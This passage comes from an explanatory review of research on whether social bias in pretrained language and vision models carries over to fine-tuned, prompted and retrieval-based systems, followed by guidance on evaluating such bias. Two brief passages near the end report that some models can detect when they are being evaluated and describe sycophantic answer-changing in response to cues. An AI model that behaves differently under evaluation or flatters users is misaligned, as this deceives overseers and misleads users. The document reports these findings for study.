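Upstream and downstream bias were nonetheless correlated in the unaltered model, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause. Text on the web links nurses with "she", and so do the biographies, which also come from the web. They tested this with a regression, a method for estimating how strongly each of several factors goes with an outcome when the others stay fixed:

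$$\log(\text{TPR ratio}_{m,y})=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{PRB}_{m,y,s}+\beta_2\,\pi_y+f_s+c_m$$

In this equation, $\pi_y$ is the share of an occupation's biographies that use "she", which is the paper's measure of dataset bias. Earlier, $\pi_y$ meant a probability. The terms $f_s$ and $c_m$ account for differences between test sentences $s$ and between model versions $m$.

In the unaltered model, upstream bias explained only 3% of the variation in downstream bias. Adding the share of "she" biographies raised this to 50%. It also turned the coefficient on upstream bias from slightly positive (0.043) to slightly negative (−0.068), the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

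Across all the pretrained versions, the coefficients were −0.018 for upstream bias and 0.633 for dataset bias. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of "she" biographies is therefore associated with a 6.5% rise in the true positive ratio. The largest change in upstream bias that SentDebias achieved, a drop of 0.3 for nurses, is associated with a rise of only 0.5%. The comparison depends on what counts as a large change, but even a drop of 1 would be associated with a rise of less than 2%.

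The results for the comments are less one-sided. A 0.1 increase in negative sentiment, about one standard deviation, is associated with a 3.7% rise in false positives, and a ten-point increase in the share of a term's mentions that are toxic is associated with a 6.3% rise. Steed and colleagues call the effect of dataset bias "much larger", but in the unaltered model the two coefficients are nearly equal, at 0.591 and 0.650, and both are statistically significant. The evidence of transfer also depends on how upstream bias is measured. The upstream coefficient is not significant when the measure is based on the probability the model assigns to each identity term in toxic sentences.

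Steed and colleagues repeated the upstream test on the biography model after fine-tuning. The pronoun gap before fine-tuning had no detectable effect on the gap afterward (coefficient 0.046, standard error 0.575). They take this as a sign that fine-tuning also changes the model's internal associations, but the standard error is large enough that the gap could have carried over in full.

### Repairing the fine-tuning data

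Steed and colleagues dropped biographies with the more common pronoun until each occupation was balanced, but this hardly helped. The pattern of downstream bias still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. The share of "she" biographies predicts the bias in the regression but does not directly cause it, and the remaining biographies still describe women and men in different words. The 6.5% figure therefore does not predict what a developer would achieve by rebalancing the data, for example by adding biographies of female surgeons.

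Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, got a different result when they rebalanced the same collection of biographies for RoBERTa. The correlation between the gap in true positive rates and the share of women in each occupation fell from 0.76 to 0.32 after they dropped biographies to equalise the numbers of women and men. One possible reason is that their biographies still contained pronouns and names, so balancing weakened a clue that was never available to Steed's classifier.

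The repair also left the information about gender in the model's embeddings and only stopped the final classification layer from using it. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only that layer on the original data, the correlation returned to 0.70. If the hospital group passed such a model to another department with its own skewed records, the gap could come back.

Removing clues to gender seems to work better. Baksi and colleagues also found that rebalancing had no effect on BERT's bias. They then searched its embeddings for words close to "he" and "she" and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. Downstream bias in the pretrained model fell for every occupation. This supports Steed's emphasis on the fine-tuning data, but reducing bias through that data takes more than equal numbers of men and women.

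### When the prejudice comes from pretraining

For the comments, Steed and colleagues went further than rebalancing and deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term, so the classifier could learn nothing about those terms from fine-tuning. If downstream bias came only from the fine-tuning data, the pattern of bias should have disappeared. It remained almost unchanged in the pretrained model, where its correlation with the original pattern was 0.93, but disappeared in the model without pretraining, where the correlation was 0.09 (not significantly different from zero).

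The pretrained classifier flagged the single word "gay" as toxic, which is a plain example of bias transfer. Steed and colleagues suggest that it learned this association from the word's use as an insult on the web. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't trace the association to particular pretraining text.

The result also helps explain why the upstream changes achieved so little. The correlation was 0.93 with pretraining but no mentions in the fine-tuning data, and 0.64 with the mentions but no pretraining. Only removing both sources brought it close to zero. Either source can supply much of the bias on its own, so removing only one will tend to leave much of it in place. Even a few mentions in the fine-tuning data were enough for the model without pretraining to show the same biases as the pretrained one.

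A weakness of the comparison is that the toxicity classifier without pretraining was only 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one, and a bad classifier may lose a pattern by making more random errors. But poor accuracy can't easily explain the fall from 0.64 to 0.09, since neither of those models was pretrained.

### How far the result reaches

Steed and colleagues studied two classification tasks in English, and they warn that the results may not hold for other tasks, languages or kinds of bias. Both datasets were also large. Few developers have 400,000 labelled biographies. The pretrained model might matter much more with only a few hundred, but the paper doesn't test this.

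The upstream changes were also limited. The noise affected only the embedding matrix, not the layers above it. SentDebias barely changed the upstream pattern, which still had a correlation of 0.87 with the original even at the highest setting, so a large change in the downstream pattern would have been surprising.

A projection like SentDebias may also hide bias instead of removing it. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined word embeddings after a similar projection, which Liang and colleagues later adapted into SentDebias. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original embeddings, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. After debiasing, a clustering algorithm still sorted the words by their original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before. The word "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it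 was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", and a classifier can use those neighbours just as well.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected projections of this kind to change the association test's score without changing downstream bias, and chose other methods. Liang and colleagues had also found that they needed to re-estimate the gender directions and repeat the debiasing each time they fine-tuned BERT. Steed and colleagues applied the method only before fine-tuning. Their result is a good reason not to rely on SentDebias applied only at that stage, but weaker evidence against upstream repair in general.

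Another kind of upstream repair has worked. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task, using either a penalty for relying on identity terms or training that hides attributes such as gender. They then fine-tuned it again without these measures, and the reduction in bias often lasted. In one hate speech test, the measured gap in false positives between identity groups was 10.0, compared with 17.7 when the first round had no penalty. Both rounds of that test used data from the same source, which is the easiest case, but they also found benefits on new tasks.

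The doubts about SentDebias don't apply to the experiment without pretraining, which removes all upstream bias. That experiment shows that training on a large set of biographies is enough to create the bias against female surgeons. It doesn't rule out an effect of pretraining when the dataset is small or, like the scrubbed comments, contains no examples of the group.

In the paper, Steed and colleagues call upstream repairs "mostly futile in the cases we study" and encourage developers to pay more attention to the quality of the fine-tuning data. In their conference slides, they give milder advice, describing debiasing both upstream and downstream as better than an upstream fix alone, and choosing the data carefully at both stages as best. This fits the experiment with the scrubbed comments, where the bias disappeared only when neither stage could supply it.

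## 2022 to 2026: later tests of bias transfer and their use in evaluating models

Steed's experiment used one language model and two large fine-tuning datasets. Other studies used smaller datasets or image models, and some did no fine-tuning. Their main results conflict, with some reporting that bias transfers strongly and others that it barely transfers.

### Fine-tuning: what new data can overwrite

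Before Steed's work, Jin and colleagues found that reductions in bias made in one round of fine-tuning often last through another. The table shows their harder tests, in which the second round used a new dataset or task. The hate speech rows give the sum of the gaps between each identity group's false positive rate and the overall rate. The dialect row gives accuracy on tweets in African American English, all of which Jin and colleagues treated as harmless. The last row gives the gap in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

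| Second task | Better if | No first round | First round without repair | First round with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab | lower | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront | lower | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Toxicity, African American English | higher | 78.8 | 79.0 | 81.2 |
| Coreference | lower | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

In both hate speech tests, most of the improvement came from the extra round of training, and the further gain from the repair is within the ± ranges in the paper. The dialect result is clearer. For coreference, the first round made the bias worse, and the repair undid only part of the increase. Repairing the model directly on the hate speech tasks worked much better, with gaps of 4.2 and 3.8, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that upstream repair can't match this. Upstream repair is more convenient because whoever runs the second round needs no demographic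 labels or list of identity terms.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why a bias can outlast fine-tuning. They start with a linear classifier with weights $w$. Each fine-tuning example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\bigl(\sigma(w^\top x_i)-y_i\bigr)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma(w^\top x_i)$ is the predicted probability. The change is always a multiple of $x_i$. Suppose some feature corresponds to a direction $u$ that is perpendicular to every fine-tuning example, so that $u^\top x_i=0$. Then $u^\top w$ never changes, however long the training lasts, and the classifier keeps whatever reliance on that feature it had before. RoBERTa is not linear, but the argument fits Steed's experiment with the scrubbed comments, where the bias against identity terms survived fine-tuning on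 data that never mentioned them.

Salman and colleagues tested bias transfer by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet. After pretraining on these and fine-tuning on pictures without squares, a square in a test picture still caused errors. The effect was stronger when they froze every layer but the last than when they fine-tuned all layers. Under full fine-tuning, most other network designs resisted it better than their main one, ResNet-18. They then added squares to fine-tuning pictures at random, so that a square no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias under full fine-tuning but not with frozen layers.

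They also found biases that nobody had planted. ImageNet has a category for chain-link fences, while CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures, does not. When they laid a fence pattern over CIFAR-10 pictures, models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 gave skewed answers, but models trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. A large fine-tuning dataset is therefore not enough to remove a bias if it has no examples of the feature involved.

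Fine-tuning on balanced data did not always remove the bias either. Salman and colleagues pretrained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 faces, with equal numbers of men and women in each age group. Even when fine-tuning could update every layer, the model relied on gender more than one pretrained on balanced data did.

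Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, although they used the same collection of celebrity photographs. They pretrained one model to distinguish men from women and three control models on other attributes, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 photographs to recognise features such as earrings. For 4 of 11 features, the gendered model had a larger gap in false positives between women and men than any control model. The difference disappeared as the fine-tuning data increased, at around 512 photographs for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Given this result, it is less surprising that pretraining mattered so little with Steed's 400,000 biographies, though images and text may differ.

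Small changes to the fine-tuning data also greatly reduced bias. In one test, women were 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the model's false positive rate was 46 percentage points lower for women than for men. Raising the share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of accuracy, and raising it to 40% cut it to 5 points with a small loss. Rebalancing the biographies in Steed's experiment had almost no effect. Rebalancing may work best when the bias is a simple correlation between gender and one label, as in Wang and Russakovsky's test.

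Wang and Russakovsky suggest that their findings differ from those of Salman and colleagues because the earlier study froze layers. That could explain the results for the yellow squares but not for the faces, where the bias persisted under full fine-tuning too. The two groups also used different standards: Salman and colleagues looked for any remaining effect of pretraining, while Wang and Russakovsky asked how far better data could shrink the gap. Data can shrink the gap a great deal without removing every effect of pretraining.

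### Prompting and retrieval

Those three studies used models that are small by today's standards. Many developers now adapt a much larger model by writing a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. The Apple study *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bias transfers in this case. It tested Llama 3 (in two sizes), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, each identified by an occupation.

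For each of 40 occupations, the researchers took the rate at which the model chose it in sentences with "he" and subtracted the rate for "she". They calculated this difference once from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations of the text, and again after prompting it with a multiple-choice question. Across occupations, the two sets of differences correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, but as low as 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

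The gender correlation is so high partly because both measurements used the same weights, sentences and score. Sivakumar and colleagues consider the shared score an advantage, since earlier studies may have missed a link by using mismatched measures. That's a fair point, but the shared score also makes theirs an easier test than Steed's.

The amount of bias can also change a lot even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers used a prompt without worked examples, although the occupations were still biased in the same directions.

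When a preface stated that all workers in stereotypically male jobs were women and all workers in stereotypically female jobs were men, the correlation turned negative in three of the four models but stayed at 0.87 in Falcon. A milder preface, which said "most" instead of "all", cut the average bias in Llama 3 8B from 27.8% to 9.3%. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that fairer pretrained models are the most direct remedy, but they never altered a pretrained model, and in their tests a sentence in the prompt reversed the correlation in three models.

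In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025), Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues studied retrieval, which also needs no fine-tuning. They tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2. In one experiment, they measured how much closer each of 1,000 portraits of Black women lay to 25 positive words than to 25 negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 sentences that best matched each portrait, and averaged how positive those sentences were. Across 114 analyses of this kind, the upstream and downstream measures had an average correlation of 0.83.

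This nearly measures the same thing twice, because retrieval relies on closeness in the same embedding space. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link is not automatic, since the correlation varied between groups. In one experiment with BLIP-2, it was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men. Of the 114 analyses, 42 are baselines, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant text, but the average correlation without them is still about 0.82. A more serious limitation is that each correlation compares items within one group, so it doesn't show how much worse the results are for Black women than for White women.

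### Ten CLIP models, one language model

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) connected each of ten CLIP models of similar accuracy to a language model, Phi-3, to build systems that answer questions about pictures and write captions. They froze CLIP and Phi-3 and trained only a small network between them. They then compared the bias of the CLIP models with that of the finished systems, in 28 combinations of measures and attributes. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

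Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, since with so few models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. But most of the 28 results were weak, so the study is unlikely to have missed a consistent correlation as strong as 0.83.

Ramos and colleagues' explanation is that training makes the ten systems more alike, because it adjusts every connecting network to the same fixed target, the embedding space of the frozen language model. The average similarity between models in how they arranged a set of pictures rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterwards, and its standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003. With the systems nearly identical, the small remaining differences in their bias are mostly noise, and the choice of CLIP model hardly matters.

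All ten systems could still share a bias that came from Phi-3 or from their common training data, and a comparison between CLIP models would not detect it.

### Whether the correlations refute Steed's result

The method of adaptation explains part of the disagreement. Prompting and retrieval add no training data that could overwrite a model's associations. Freezing the pretrained layers matters less than it might seem, because Ramos and colleagues froze CLIP and found no consistent transfer, while Salman and colleagues left every layer trainable and found some. The content of the new data appears to matter more. Biases persisted when the data included nothing about the group or feature concerned, and often faded when the data were plentiful and relevant. The balanced faces are an exception.

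The studies also make different comparisons, so their findings are compatible. Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within a model, while Ramos and colleagues compared one model with another. A model may associate nursing with women both before and after adaptation, so that its scores correlate across occupations, but switching to a less biased pretrained model may still not reduce bias after adaptation.

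Correlations alone cannot refute Steed's result, because the main evidence for it came from altering the pretrained model and seeing how little the adapted model changed. Steed and colleagues found correlations too, and traced the one for occupations largely to the fine-tuning data. Sivakumar and colleagues say they make no causal claim, and Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established causality.

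These studies do refute the broader belief that upstream bias never matters. When a model is prompted instead of fine-tuned, any bias must come from its weights or the prompt, so upstream repair is more promising than in Steed's setting. But a repair could still lower the upstream bias score without changing the model's behaviour. Testing this would require comparing a model's answers to the same prompts before and after a repair, which neither 2025 study did.

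### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a base model (the model that pretraining produces) in several further stages before releasing it to the public as a chatbot. These include instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses, and preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

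There appear to be no 2026 studies that follow a social bias through these stages. The closest evidence is a small comparison by Sivakumar and colleagues of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Falcon. Instruction tuning changed the models' weights but hardly changed the pattern of bias across occupations, with correlations of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral, but only from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon. The pattern may have persisted because general instruction data contain little that would teach a model new associations between gender and jobs.

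Research on other kinds of bias suggests that later training can add biases as well as preserve them. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied models' tendency to repeat one answer when many are acceptable, such as always naming the monarch when asked for a random butterfly. The researchers tested 4,442 such questions on Olmo 3 7B, whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. The share of questions with a dominant answer rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 51.5% after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the increase came from preferences that disappeared when the researchers reworded the question. The share of questions with preferences that persisted after rewording rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%.

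Other biases are almost absent until late in training. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), a chat version of OLMo 3.1 developed a preference for harmless options during preference tuning. A reasoning version of OLMo 3 went through the same stages without developing it, perhaps because its preference data ranked the quality of reasoning rather than an assistant's conduct. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that four of five base models almost never changed their answers in response to cues such as a suggested answer, doing so 0.2% to 4% as often as the versions with further training. If some social biases also appear late, a test of the base model will miss them.

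### What an evaluator can learn from the base model

Evaluators can reasonably use a base model's bias score to choose which groups or occupations to examine first, especially if developers will use the model through prompts. But the score poorly predicts how large the bias will be in a product, as with Llama 3 70B. It is even less useful once a developer has fine-tuned the model on their own large dataset. If that dataset never mentions a group, though, any bias the base model has against that group deserves more attention, because fine-tuning is unlikely to correct it.

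The score also depends on the test material and its wording. Ramos and colleagues found that the CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on a whole picture collection had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. Vo and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models, including the commercial models Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and only about a quarter of the preferences they found with one wording remained after rewording. An evaluator therefore needs several wordings and material similar to what the product will handle.

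When a system helps decide who gets a job or a loan, a bias score for its base model can't replace a test of the deployed system. Suppose the hospital group replaces its fine-tuned classifier with a chatbot prompted to find surgeons. The group's developer should run that prompt on labelled biographies and compare the shares of female and male surgeons that the chatbot finds. A new prompt can shrink or reverse a bias, so the developer should repeat the test whenever the prompt changes or the chatbot's maker releases a new version.

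In a 2022 policy article for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, Caliskan and Steed made recommendations for products as well as models. They favour defining unacceptable uses of AI, requiring extra checks on high-risk products, and standardising how developers issue safety updates and recalls. They also see a role for third-party audits and impact assessments, and they cite researchers' calls for incident reporting and for notice to people subject to automated decisions. The article discusses iGPT's pictures and then hiring and policing, without evidence that iGPT's associations reach products used in those areas. The case for audits doesn't depend on that evidence, because an audit of a product can catch a bias from any source. Recalling a pretrained model would be useful mainly for biases that transfer to products.

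Steed's two government papers from 2026 are about measurement in general, not social bias. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), including Steed, analysed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The announcement, NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which covers the wider range of questions that the test represents. Evaluators should state which they are reporting.

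Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate how difficult each question is. In a simple version, the chance that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly is given by

$$\log\frac{P_{mi}}{1-P_{mi}}=a_m+b_i$$

where $a_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is how easy the question is. Treating the $b_i$ as random draws from a larger pool lets an evaluator estimate how much the result might change with other questions. The same concern applies to an association test with six photographs per group, where a new set of photographs could reverse the result.

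In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues, again including Steed, explain why testing before release is not enough. Such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, a model can respond differently to the same input, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. They also report that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. At the hospital, a field study could record which surgeons the recruiters invite after reading the chatbot's list.
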